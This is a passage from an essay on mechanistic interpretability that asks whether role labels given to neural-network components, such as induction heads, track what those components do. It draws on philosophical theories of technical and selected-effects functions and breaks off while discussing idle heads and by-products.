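# Assigning functions to components of trained AI systems, and whether the labels match what the components do

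## What it means to give a trained component a role

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that examines the computations inside trained neural networks to explain how they produce their behaviour. Researchers single out parts of a network, here called components, and often give them role labels, which are names such as "name mover", "planner" or "monitor" that describe what a component does or is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one aim of the field as checking AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning. Anyone who relies on a role label for that purpose needs to know whether the component does what the label implies.

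The induction head is a simple case. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found these components in small language models, which predict the next word of a text (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability that the model will produce the word that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat", and once "sat" is in place, it promotes "on".

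If the label is right, it should not matter what A and B are. If the first sentence were "The cat slept on the mat", the head should promote "slept". If the current word has not occurred before, the head should contribute almost nothing, and Elhage and colleagues report that it then attends to a marker at the start of the text. They also gave the model a sequence of random words, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which does not help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right places in the earlier copies.

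Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned that test into a definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They define an induction head as one that shows two properties on a repeated random sequence. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to whatever came next the last time the current word appeared. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the model's score for the word it attends to. They use random sequences because, on normal prose, a cruder head could look the same by attending to any earlier word that might plausibly fit. Heads show the two properties to varying degrees, and Olsson and colleagues apply the name to a group that shows them far more than chance would produce.

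### Inside a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, the architecture behind most current AI assistants. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). "Ralph" may be one token when it follows a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Finally, it converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and uses the logits to compute the probability that each token comes next.

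Each layer has an attention part and a part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running sum is known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out in full; without the normalisation steps, and with the inputs to each part left implicit, it comes to

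$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector a token starts with, $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and the terms in brackets are what the two parts of layer $k$ add. This sum makes it practical to study components one at a time, because a researcher can isolate, delete, or replace what a single component added.

Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For every token, each head computes three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, weights each value by how well its key matches, and adds the weighted mix to the current token's stream. The MLP works on one token's stream at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called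 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds the result back to the stream.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each position some information about the token just before it. In the cat sentence, the position of "sat" therefore contains information about "cat". The induction head uses this information to build its keys, so the key at "sat" means roughly "comes after cat" and matches the query at the second "cat". The head attends to "sat" and adds a vector that raises the logit of "sat". A model with a single attention layer cannot do this, because the induction head uses the earlier head's output.

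Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, and each one does not reliably do a single recognisable job. A neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore also work with features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that researchers treat as representing one concept. Barez and colleagues more strictly require that the feature's activation both predict the concept's presence and have a causal effect on it.

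A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers credit with a given task. The two heads above form a small circuit, but they cover only part of the route from input to output. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) discuss a model that continues "ABABA" with "B". On the strictest definition they discuss, a complete account would also have to explain how the model identifies the input as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B".

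### Four ways to examine a component

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether the activations at the position of "sat" carry information about the preceding word, a researcher could record activations from many texts, train a classifier to name the preceding word, and score it on texts it has not seen. A good score means that the information is there, but the network may not use it.

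To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with zero or an average and compare the model's behaviour before and after. If the induction head does what its label implies, ablating it should make "sat" less likely after the second "cat" and have little effect on text without repetition.

Activation patching uses two runs of the model. In the version that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes, the researcher stores the activations from one input, runs the model on another, and replaces one component's activation with the stored value. For example, one could store the induction head's output at the end of the "slept" sentence and insert it at the same point in the "sat" sentence. If the head's label is right, this should make "slept" more likely relative to "sat". Patching cannot detect information that the two inputs share. In an example from Sharkey and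 colleagues, patching between "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" can locate components that matter for the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", but not the information that the answer is a city.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations, or increases a feature's activation, to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. If a feature stands for the colour blue, increasing its activation partway through a neutral sentence should make words related to blue more likely.

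### Activity and role

Suppose a researcher examines a model that writes verse and finds a feature that is active on rhyming words. Anyone with the texts and the activations can check that pattern. If the researcher says the feature "plans the rhyme", that is a claim about what the pattern is for. It implies that the feature represents a word the model has not yet written, and that this influences the earlier words so that the line can end on it. The same pattern could appear if the feature only registered a rhyme after the fact, or if it accompanied some other process that produces the rhyme.

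Sharkey and colleagues say that a description of a component's role can give the causes of its activation or the effects that follow, and preferably both. The definition of an induction head gives both, with prefix matching as the cause and copying as the effect. But Olsson and colleagues also introduce the induction head as "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence", and the word "function" can mean more than a list of causes and effects. An induction head also takes up memory on a chip and lengthens the computation, but nobody would call either of those its function. Naming a function means picking one effect out of many as the important one, and measurements alone do not establish the grounds for that choice.

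Labels also imply comparisons. Olsson and colleagues chose "induction" by analogy with inductive reasoning, which infers that B will probably follow A because it did before. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons and heads seem to read information from the residual stream and write back its negative, and suggested that these components do a kind of "memory management". They observed a relation between input and output weights, and the role comes from comparing this to how a computer frees up storage. They offered the label cautiously, adding that the deletion might happen only under certain conditions. "Planner" and "monitor" compare what a component does to human activities, so they have more implications that could turn out not to apply.

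A label can go beyond the evidence in this way and still be right if its further implications hold up. The rest of this report judges role labels by whether they track components. A label tracks a component if it correctly predicts the component's effects under inputs and interventions that nobody used to choose the label. Testing a label on the examples used to choose it would be far too easy, since it was picked to fit them.

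Whether an experiment counts as evidence that a label tracks what a component does can depend on how the label is defined at the time. Elhage and colleagues first identified induction heads by how strongly they drew on the output of an earlier head, and looked at how they behaved on a paragraph of Harry Potter. Random tokens were then a new kind of input, so success on them supported the label. Olsson and colleagues later made that behaviour the definition, so success on random tokens now only qualifies a head for the name. Other evidence is needed for broader claims, such as their still disputed claim that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context.

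A label can easily be too broad or too narrow. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention heads that help a model determine the meaning of an ambiguous word, leaves open whether the heads serve only ambiguous words or relate any word to its context. "Disambiguation head" and "context head" would fit the ambiguous words in that experiment equally well. The two labels imply different behavior on words with one meaning, so a researcher who never tests such words has no basis for preferring either. For reasons like this, Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat role descriptions as hypotheses, and they complain that the field has too often presented them as conclusions.

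### Parts that nobody specified

When people disagree about what a part of an artefact is for, the obvious first step is usually to ask the designer. An engineer who designs a pump decides what the valve must do. A programmer who writes a routine called "sort names" intends it to sort names, so if it doesn't, it has a bug.

Nobody can take that step with a trained network. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training objective, which for a language model is typically to predict the next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, billions of them in a large model, to reduce the prediction error. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". No functional specification exists for a given head or feature, so there is no standard to check it against if it does something unexpected.

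Engineers built attention heads so that they can move information between tokens, which MLPs cannot do. They also made induction heads possible by using two attention layers instead of one. But no one reserved a particular head for induction or asked for the behaviour, and researchers came across it after training.

Elhage and colleagues compare their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison fits the method better than it fits the labels. The parts of a compiled program usually had names in the original source code, so a recovered name may or may not match the original, whereas a network's components had no earlier names. There may not even be a good name for a component, because a network can represent things in ways that people lack the vocabulary to describe, as Barez and colleagues point out.

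A designer's specification would have answered two questions together, but trained components have no specification, so the questions have to be answered separately. The first is what makes a role label true. Some philosophers hold that the functions of artefacts are mind-dependent, meaning that they exist only in relation to someone's intentions, beliefs or use. On that view, it is unclear whether an induction head had any function before researchers took an interest in it. If a part's function instead depends on what it contributes to the system, or on why training left it there, the label could have been true before researchers studied the part.

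The other question is what evidence shows that a label matches what the component does. Researchers can make a good deal of progress on this question while philosophers still debate the first, because the answer depends on predictions that researchers can check. But two people might agree on every prediction about an induction head and still disagree over whether copying is its function or just something it does.

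## How philosophers of technology tie functions to human purposes and cognition

Philosophers of technology have the same kind of disagreement about the functions of screwdrivers, coins and television sets. Most start from the view that technical functions are mind-dependent, and Kroes (2010) explains why in *Theories of Technical Functions*. Saying that a television is for showing pictures suggests a goal, but it would be odd to say that the television itself has goals. Attributing the goal to the people who build and watch televisions avoids this problem.

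But a television also needs the right parts inside, because intentions alone can't make an object show pictures. The main accounts differ in how they combine what people intend with what the object can physically do.

### Functions that people assign

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), John Searle argues that functions exist only in relation to observers and users. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition don't depend on what anyone thinks of it, but he says it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. He thinks this holds for all functions, including biological ones. When we call pumping blood the heart's function, we presuppose that survival is valuable.

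In *Screwdriver Philosophy*, Kroes (2003) interprets Searle as setting two conditions for saying that the function of X is to do Y. First, X and Y must belong to a larger system in which values, purposes or goals play a part. Second, X must be supposed to do Y. This requires more than causation, because a faulty X that never does Y can still have that function.

According to Searle, an object is a screwdriver only because people have made it one, but anyone can then check that it is, so functions aren't a matter of opinion. He says the same about banknotes, except that they work as money only while people collectively accept them as money, whereas a screwdriver works because of its physical make-up.

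The hardest case for Searle is a coin that someone uses to turn a screw. He agrees in a footnote that the coin is not a screwdriver. But he also writes that nobody doubts whether a thing is really a screwdriver, because its physical features enable it to function as one, and the coin has those features too. Kroes considers two replies Searle could make. The first is that a coin can turn screws only in some settings, but a carpenter's screwdriver is useless on a tiny mechanism and is still a screwdriver. The second is that the designer's intention decides what a thing is, and the mint designed the coin to be money. Searle would then have to explain why designers' intentions count for more than users', which he does not discuss.

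Kroes also worries that intentions play no role in Searle's account. If the right physical features are enough, "this has the function of driving screws" means no more than "this has a structure that will drive screws under certain conditions". Kroes thinks intentions are still needed to account for wear and damage. A good screwdriver can wear down into a bad one and eventually into something that isn't a screwdriver at all. Placing an object on that scale requires judging how well a screwdriver ought to work, and that judgement depends on people's purposes.

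In *What Functions Explain* (2001), Peter McLaughlin holds that an agent's beliefs and desires alone give an object its function, regardless of what the object can do. As Kroes reconstructs the view, an object X is for an activity φ, relative to an agent A's mental states, if those states confer that function on X. The beliefs need not be true, nor the desires rational. This view fits failed inventions well. A pump that never moved any water was still for pumping, because its maker meant it to pump.

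The account has more trouble with someone who tries to use a telephone as a stapler. By McLaughlin's standard, the person's beliefs and desires are enough to give the telephone the function of stapling, and Kroes expects most people to reject that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the philosophy of technology makes a similar point about perpetual motion machines. Many people have tried to build them, but there is no such kind of artefact.

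### Claiming a function and giving one

Philosophers of technology often say that people "ascribe" functions to things, and Sven Ove Hansson pointed out in 2006 that the word has two meanings. If I tell a friend that the object in my violin case is a shoulder rest, I make a descriptive ascription, which expresses a belief and could be wrong. If I decide to use a cushion as a shoulder rest, I make a performative ascription, which gives the cushion a new function. Kroes uses "function ascription" only for the descriptive claim, which is true or false, and calls the performative act, which succeeds or fails, a "function assignment".

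Kroes argues that functions can depend on minds only through acts of assigning them. If an object were a shoulder rest because people believed it was one, the belief would create the very fact it is meant to fit. The explanation would also be circular, because a theory of when people are justified in claiming that something has a function can't explain this by appealing to such claims. Acts of assignment avoid both problems. Just as signing documents can create a company, deciding to use a cushion in a certain way could give it a function.

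Kroes's archaeologist digs up a tool and wants to know what it was for. She assumes that its makers and users settled this by their intentions. If so, the function depends on their minds and not on hers, and she can be wrong about what function they assigned. The inventor of the first corkscrew, by contrast, both gives the object its function and claims that it has that function. On Amie Thomasson's theory of artefacts, her claim cannot be false, provided that her assignment meets the conditions for creating a new kind of artefact. Others might also require a group to accept the assignment, in which case Robinson Crusoe could not create a new kind of artefact alone on his island.

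A researcher who calls an attention head a "name mover" may be making a claim or assigning a function. In the first case she resembles the archaeologist, except that no maker intended anything for that head. In the second she resembles the inventor, and the label may be true just because she gave it. Sharkey and colleagues ask for role descriptions to be treated as hypotheses, which means treating them as claims, because nobody can test a decision for truth.

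### For driving screws, or a screwdriver

Assigning a function to an object is not always enough to give it that function. Requiring the assignment to succeed would explain why a telephone cannot be made a stapler this way, since it does not staple, but success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an object a particular kind of thing. A television with a broken switch is still a television, even though my attempt to use it fails, and a coin does not become a screwdriver when someone drives a screw with it.

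"Function" covers two different properties, which Kroes writes as "X is for φ-ing" and "X is a φ-er". Something can be for φ-ing without being a φ-er. While someone is using a coin to drive a screw, the coin is for driving screws, but it isn't a screwdriver. Kroes assumes that every φ-er is for φ-ing, setting aside cases such as model boats, which may be boats but don't carry anyone across water.

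"Name mover", "planner" and "monitor" all have the form "φ-er". If a head moves names on a certain set of prompts in an experiment, this shows that it can move names there, and perhaps that it is for moving names there. The coin easily passes this sort of test. Calling the head a name mover means that it is a certain kind of component, so we would expect it to move names on other prompts too.

Some names also imply a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a knife with a cutter. Wires, welding torches and water jets all cut, but a knife cuts in one particular way, which its designers need to know to make one. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, so "induction head", like "cutter", doesn't specify a mechanism. Anyone who assumes it implies the two-head mechanism from the previous section is treating it like "knife", although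 another mechanism could in principle produce the same scores.

### Functions within a plan for use

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory that gives both intentions and physical capacities a place. They called it ICE, because it draws on intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function. Its central notion is a use plan, a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal with the help of an object. For a kettle, the plan is roughly to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Vaccari (2011), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, reproduces the conditions from their 2004 statement. An agent *a* ascribes the capacity to φ to an artefact *x* as a function, relative to a use plan *p* and an account *A*, if and only if:

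- I: *a* believes that *x* has the capacity to φ when someone manipulates it in carrying out *p*, and also believes that if *p* reaches its goals, this is due in part to that capacity;
- C: *a* can justify both beliefs on the basis of *A*;
- E: the agents *d* who developed *p* intentionally selected *x* for the capacity to φ, and intentionally communicated *p* to other agents *u*.

The kettle meets all three conditions. Its owner believes that it can heat water and that this is partly why following the plan produces tea. The account *A* describes how the object behaves. To justify such beliefs, Houkes and Vermaas's later work requires a designer to have technical knowledge but lets an ordinary user rely on what someone else says. The people who worked out the plan chose a kettle because it heats water, and told others how to use it. The telephone fails condition C, because nobody has an account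 of telephones that would justify believing that they can staple.

Houkes and Vermaas treat functions as relative to plans, so a coin can have more than one. If people pass on the trick of turning screws with coins, coins have that function relative to the trick and keep the function of money relative to shopping, though this leaves open whether a coin is a screwdriver.

One of their own examples is a harder case. A gardener notices that spilled coffee grounds stop cats from digging holes in her garden. She starts spreading them on purpose but never tells anyone. She has a plan, and it works because of what the grounds can do, but she hasn't communicated it, so the grounds have no function under the E condition as stated. It seems strange that they would gain one when she mentions the plan to a neighbour.

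Kroes instead objects to how Houkes and Vermaas explain the mind-dependence of functions. They trace it to the I condition, which contains only beliefs about what the object can do. If Kroes's argument about ascriptions is right, such beliefs can't make a function exist. He thinks Houkes and Vermaas could still defend mind-dependence by relying on the E condition, because people who select an object for a capacity can be said to assign it a function.

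### Kroes's hybrid account

Kroes bases his own account on how engineers describe what they make. A functional description treats a device as a black box and gives the output that people want for each input. A structural description covers the materials and parts in the box and leaves out what they are for. Engineers need the structural description to build the device and the functional one to say what it is supposed to do.

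He concludes that technical functions are hybrid, in that they depend on both function assignments and physical properties, and neither is enough alone. To be justified in calling something a screwdriver, I need good reason to believe that a person or group assigned it the function of driving screws and that it has suitable physical properties. The telephone doesn't qualify because it lacks those properties, and neither does a splinter of metal that happens to fit a screw, because nobody has assigned it a function.

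Kroes thinks that in engineered objects, physical structure does more than make it possible to assign a function. A television's structure results from a design that specified what the television was to do, whereas someone crossing a brook can use a stone that was already lying there as a stepping stone.

Kroes's account still has trouble with the coin and the broken television. The coin is not a screwdriver, even though it has been assigned that function and has suitable properties, and the television is still a television after losing some of the properties it needs. Kroes accepts that he needs further conditions to separate assignments that determine what kind of thing an object is from those that don't. He calls finding these conditions "the hard problem" and leaves it unsolved, so his account is an outline.

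### Functions as contributions to a system

Robert Cummins's causal-role account, from his 1975 article "Functional Analysis", makes no mention of designers or users. Kroes gives a "Cummins-style" version of it. Object X has the function to φ, relative to a system S with the capacity to ψ, if:

1. X is part of S;
2. X has the capacity to φ;
3. X's capacity to φ contributes causally to S's capacity to ψ.

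This applies unchanged to an induction head. Let S be the language model, ψ continuing a repeated passage, and φ the prefix matching and copying that define the head. The head is part of the model. The tests on random tokens show that it has the capacity φ, and if ablating it makes the model worse at repeated passages, that is evidence that φ contributes to ψ. The head had this function before anyone looked for it.

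It is hard to keep the account from allowing too many functions. An induction head also lengthens the computation, which contributes to the model's capacity to consume electricity. Relative to that capacity, the head meets all three conditions for having the function of lengthening the computation. A defender can reply that this is harmless, because anyone who names a function must also name the system and the capacity, and few people want to explain this capacity. The reply is fair, but it makes the function worth mentioning depend on the interests of whoever is asking.

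Cummins's original account includes a restriction that Kroes omits. It also makes functions relative to an analytical account, which explains how the whole system's capacity arises from the simpler capacities of its parts. A contribution counts as a function only if it helps explain the capacity in that account. A count of the model's operations explains nearly all of the electricity bill, so a role called "lengthening the computation" would add little. The restriction also raises the question of whether functions depend on minds. The head's function depends on researchers after all if somebody must have produced the analysis, but not if it is enough for a correct analysis to exist, whether or not anyone knows it.

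### Computers as extensions of thinking

Brey (2005), in *The Epistemology and Ontology of Human-Computer Interaction*, ties a computer's function to its user's cognition. He starts from the psychologist Donald Norman's idea of a cognitive artifact, a device that people design to represent something for them by maintaining, displaying or operating on information. A thermometer is a cognitive artifact, but a hammer is not, even if its owner leaves it out as a reminder of an unfinished job, because nobody designed the hammer to be a reminder.

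Cognitive artifacts extend mental abilities, just as bicycles extend our ability to get around. Brey lists four such abilities. Notepads help with memory, colour charts with interpretation, filing systems with search, and diagrams with conceptual thought. Computers can help with all four and can also do some of the work themselves.

Brey distinguishes three ways in which a device can extend a human faculty. It can replace the faculty, as a car replaces the driver's legs; supplement it, as clothes add to the protection that skin gives; or enhance it by working together with it, as a telescope does with the eye. Computers can do all three. People once feared that the "electronic brain" would replace their own. A program that searches a large database supplements its user's thinking by taking over a tedious part of it. A spelling checker enhances the writer's thinking by proposing corrections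 for the writer to accept or reject. When people and computers work together this closely, Brey regards them as one hybrid cognitive system. He also wrote in 2005 that computers had never fully replaced human thinkers and that their use of language was unimpressive, but his view of functions does not depend on those remarks.

According to Brey, an artefact's functions come from the purposes that designers and users assign to it, and are "not determined by the inner workings". When a computer plays a song, its processor handles information at every step, but the listener never sees this and only wants to enjoy the music. Brey therefore says the computer's function here is to entertain, and does not count that function as cognitive. Lawson (2008), in *An Ontology of Technology*, takes a related view of technology in general, arguing that talk of function is better understood as talk about extending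 human capabilities.

Interpretability researchers want to label a model's inner workings. A person who asks an AI system to check a contract doesn't interact with its attention heads, so on Brey's account the system has a function for that person but the heads apparently have none. His discussion of everyday objects suggests one way to include such components. If I know that my knife is seven inches long, I can measure a table with it, and the knife then becomes a cognitive artifact although nobody designed it as one. Similarly, when a researcher reads a feature's activation to find out whether a model has registered a rhyme, the feature has the function of informing her. But her use of the feature doesn't establish what it does in the model, just as measuring a table with a knife doesn't show what the knife does in the kitchen.

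### Can functions be objective?

Vermaas later tried to move ICE away from beliefs in "On Unification: Taking Technical Functions as Objective (and Biological Functions as Subjective)". As Vaccari reports it, the new version drops the agent who ascribes the function. Relative to a use plan, *x* has the function to φ if it actually has the capacity to φ when someone carries out the plan, the plan's success is due partly to that capacity, and the designers selected *x* for that capacity and communicated the plan. Vermaas concluded that technical functions are "epistemically objective and ontologically subjective", which is the same combination as Searle's. Anyone can find out whether a thing has a function, but it has one only because people made plans for it.

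Vaccari does not think this brings the theory closer to the object. He says designers can select a thing only because they believe it has the capacity, so the theory is still about beliefs. He is right about the condition on designers, but his argument is less convincing for the other two conditions, which require that the artefact has the capacity and that the capacity contributes. Either could be false even if everyone believed it.

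Vaccari also criticises the wider "dual nature" programme, to which Kroes, Houkes and Vermaas all contributed. They set out to treat artefacts as both physical structures and objects of human intentions. He argues that, in practice, physical structure appears in their work only as a limit on what people may justifiably believe. He thinks this leaves out much of how technology develops. For example, text messaging began as a side feature of mobile phones, inventors have found effects by accident, and some technologies survive when a better alternative exists because switching has become too hard.

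Vaccari mentions that an intentionalist can answer some of these cases by saying that a by-product can become a function once people start using it on purpose. This answer works for text messages, which people use. It works less well for a process deep inside a machine that affects what the machine does without any user knowing about it.

In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) argue that functions cannot be the cornerstone of an account of what artefacts are, which gives up part of the view Vaccari attacks. But they put use at the centre instead, so his objection that physical structure gets too little attention still applies. Vaccari would like the programme to add a theory of systemic functions, in which an item's function is its role in bringing about a capacity of the complex system it belongs to. This theory is close to Cummins's, and it suits a trained network better than accounts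 that begin with a designer, because developers intend so little of what is inside the network.

### Things that fail

A theory of function also has to allow for malfunction. If a part had a function only while performing it, no part could ever malfunction. Vermaas and Houkes made this one of four requirements for a good theory. The theory should also separate proper functions from accidental ones, connect a function to a physical structure that could support it, and apply to new inventions.

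The causal-role account handles malfunction poorly. A broken switch can no longer turn the television on, so it fails Kroes's second condition and has no function, which means it cannot count as malfunctioning. McLaughlin's account has the opposite problem. The owner of a broken television can still want and expect pictures from it, so it keeps its function, but by the same reasoning the telephone counts as a defective stapler.

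ICE has a problem once the owner finds out what is wrong, because she stops believing that the television can show pictures and the I condition fails. Vermaas replies that having a capacity is different from being able to exercise it, so a television with a broken switch may still have the capacity to show pictures. The same reply would help the causal-role account. But the reply needs a limit, since a heap of scrap could also show pictures with enough rebuilding. Kroes's example of a worn screwdriver suggests that there is no sharp limit, and that people set one according to what they expect of the object.

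According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely held that malfunction can only mean a mismatch between what a thing does and what somebody intended it to do. In the entry, this is an objection to the idea that intentions hardly matter for the components of a larger device, because components can malfunction too, so somebody must have intended them to do something.

If that is correct, it is hard to say what a malfunctioning attention head would be. Suppose a head with high scores for induction attends to the wrong earlier word in some text. A researcher who calls it an induction head may describe this as an error, but the head might be doing something else well that the label does not cover. Without a specification, the researcher could only use the label to tell the two cases apart, and the label may be wrong.

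Developers intend the model to predict text accurately, which lets them say that it made a mistake but not which part was at fault. *Assessing the Explanatory Relevance of Ascriptions of Technical Functions*, a chapter in a book on engineering design, concludes that function ascriptions help to explain why an artefact lacks a capacity that people expected it to have. Such an explanation needs an expectation based on something other than the failing part's name.

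### What a part that nobody designed would need

Engineers often describe components without mentioning people, which might seem to make trained components easy to deal with. In *The physical connection* (2006), Vermaas found that under ICE, engineers can ascribe functions to components on the basis of physical and chemical structure alone. They have to consider users' goals and actions only when they turn to the artefact as a whole. Kroes likewise thinks that the functions of parts "deeply hidden in the inside" of a device may be easier to state formally.

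Vermaas and Kroes both think that intentions still matter when functions are described in physical terms. Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, says that purely physical descriptions of function "cloak" references to goals and actions. Kroes gives the example of a chassis. Describing it as a physical barrier that keeps other parts from moving would leave out that it is there to hold them in place. For a trained component, there may be no unstated goals to recover.

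Searle has the least trouble with this, because he already allows for functions with no practical use. He says that people assign these to naturally occurring things, such as the heart, when they explain them. Researchers could do the same for an induction head if they explained the model's behaviour in the light of some value, such as accurate prediction. On this view, however, the head had no function until someone explained it, and someone who cared about a different value could give it another function.

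McLaughlin's account requires only a person with the right beliefs and desires. On this account, if someone sincerely believes a feature is for planning and wants it to plan, then planning is its function, whatever the feature does. The account is therefore no use for checking whether such labels match what features do.

For a component to have a function under ICE, somebody would have to select it for a capacity and tell others how to use it, which can happen after training. Suppose engineers find that increasing a feature's activation makes a model's answers more polite, and they publish instructions for doing so. The feature then has the function of making answers polite, relative to those instructions. It may contribute something different when nobody is steering the model, because the engineers selected it for its effect at an unusual level of activation. Brey's account would also require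 a user whose thinking the component supports.

Developers assign functions to the whole model and to attention heads in general, but not to the particular heads that researchers label with names like "induction head". A television is different, because engineers chose each part with a job in mind. To extend his account to these heads, Kroes would have to say when the function of a whole passes to parts that nobody chose. He has not yet said which assignments count even for a coin.

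The causal-role account requires a boundary around the component, a capacity of the model to explain, and evidence that the component contributes to that capacity, all of which researchers can supply without appealing to a designer. The account suits labels meant to predict effects. But it gives no basis for claiming that a component has failed to perform its function, or that one of its contributions is its proper function and another a side effect. Biologists make such claims about hearts, which also had no designer. The usual defense of these claims is the selected-effects account, which bases a part's proper function on the history of selection that left the part in place. A trained network also has a history that might count as selection.

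## Functions derived from training history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Biologists call pumping its function and the noise a side effect, even though doctors find the noise useful. The selected-effects account bases this distinction on evolutionary history. Pumping blood well, unlike making the noise, helped animals leave more offspring, which is part of why animals have hearts today.

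The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in "Functions" (1973) that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X being there. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a leaking gas hose in a laboratory. A scientist notices the break, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's definition releasing gas is its function, which seems wrong. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions that require a history of selection, which the break doesn't have. In Millikan's version, roughly, a thing is copied from earlier things, and its function is to do what led to those earlier things being copied.

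Functions of this kind don't depend on anyone assigning them, since hearts had their history before anyone studied them. The account also allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its ancestry hasn't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories of mental content describes such functions as in some sense both normative and teleological. They set a standard that an item can fail to meet, and they help explain why the item is there.

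A trained network lacks a specification, but a history of selection could serve in its place. A researcher could then call it an error when an induction head attends to the wrong word, because training kept the head for attending to the right ones. The standard would come from the head's history, not its label. According to the same entry, defenders of the account usually have in mind natural selection or "some other similar process", which leaves open whether training is similar enough.

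### Selection without offspring

Attention heads don't reproduce, so they can't have functions if functions require reproduction. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, drops that requirement in "A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function" (2017). He defines a trait's function as an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population, so a trait that was kept while others disappeared can have a function without being copied.

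Under Garson's theory, selection can happen within one lifetime. Early in an animal's development, several nerve fibres connect to the same muscle fibre, and later all but one withdraw. Which one stays depends partly on how active each is. The surviving connection made no copies of itself, but it is there because of what it did, so it can have a function under the theory.

The requirement of a population keeps the theory from applying too widely. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves is not their function. Garson excludes them because the rocks don't affect each other's chances of lasting, whereas the nerve fibres compete for one muscle fibre. His definition comes to four conditions:

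- the items belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances;
- they differ in what they do;
- some of them last longer, or leave more copies, than others;
- the activity in question helps to explain why.

### Does gradient descent select?

The procedure that adjusts a network's parameters is called gradient descent. It works out how the loss, a number that measures the model's prediction error, would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

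$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters at step $t$, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\nabla L$ lists how the loss changes with each parameter.

To see what this does to a single head, imagine a dial that multiplies the head's output $c$, with a normal setting of 1. The effect on the loss of turning the dial up slightly is

$$g = \langle c, \nabla_h L\rangle$$

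where $h$ is the residual stream to which the head adds its output. If $g$ is negative, a larger contribution from the head would lower the loss. Real heads have no dial, but the size of a head's output weights has much the same effect. In plain gradient descent with small steps, those weights grow when $g$ is negative and shrink when it is positive.

Garson's fourth condition is met in many cases. If a head promotes "sat" at the right moments and this lowers the loss, its output weights grow because of what it does. Gradient descent is more precise here than natural selection because it calculates a separate correction for every parameter. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so it can spread a harmful gene that sits beside a helpful one. The second condition is also met, because heads start from different random values and come to do different things.

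The third condition is less straightforward because a network normally has as many heads at the end of training as at the start, so no head outlasts another. Patterns of weights inside a head do last or disappear, but Garson's condition is met only if these patterns count as the items that training retains.

The population condition is the most doubtful. Standard training alters one network in place. It doesn't try out several versions of a head and discard the worse ones, and the weights that an update replaces were never competing with the new ones. Evolutionary training methods do make many slightly altered copies of a network, test them all and keep the best. This is clearly selection, although it selects whole networks rather than their components.

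A defender could reply that the heads of one network are the population. They all add to the same residual stream and affect the same loss. Once one head reliably promotes "sat", less error remains, so the other heads are under less pressure to learn the same thing. A head that started slightly closer to the solution might take over the job, much as one nerve fibre takes over a muscle fibre. This is plausible for some heads, but researchers would have to show it case by case, since it doesn't follow from gradient descent alone.

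*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses an account of function that does not require a population. It draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who lists three processes that can stabilise a behaviour: natural selection, contribution to the survival of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the system's disposition to produce the behaviour. Training on next-word prediction or on human ratings could qualify as learning from feedback.

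Successes in this sense are successes of the whole system, such as predicting "sat". A head would get its function by contributing to them. This is the causal-role account again, except that training history determines which of the model's capacities matter. Using electricity would not count as a function of an induction head, because training reinforced only the head's contribution to predicting repeated text.

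### An idle head and a by-product

Suppose that early in training a head learns to promote "the" after "of", which lowers the loss. Later, other components learn to predict the next word from the wider context, and deleting the head no longer changes anything. Suppose also that the finished model has a feature that slightly raises the probability of plural nouns. The feature arose because vectors that serve other purposes happen to overlap, and it never lowered the loss.

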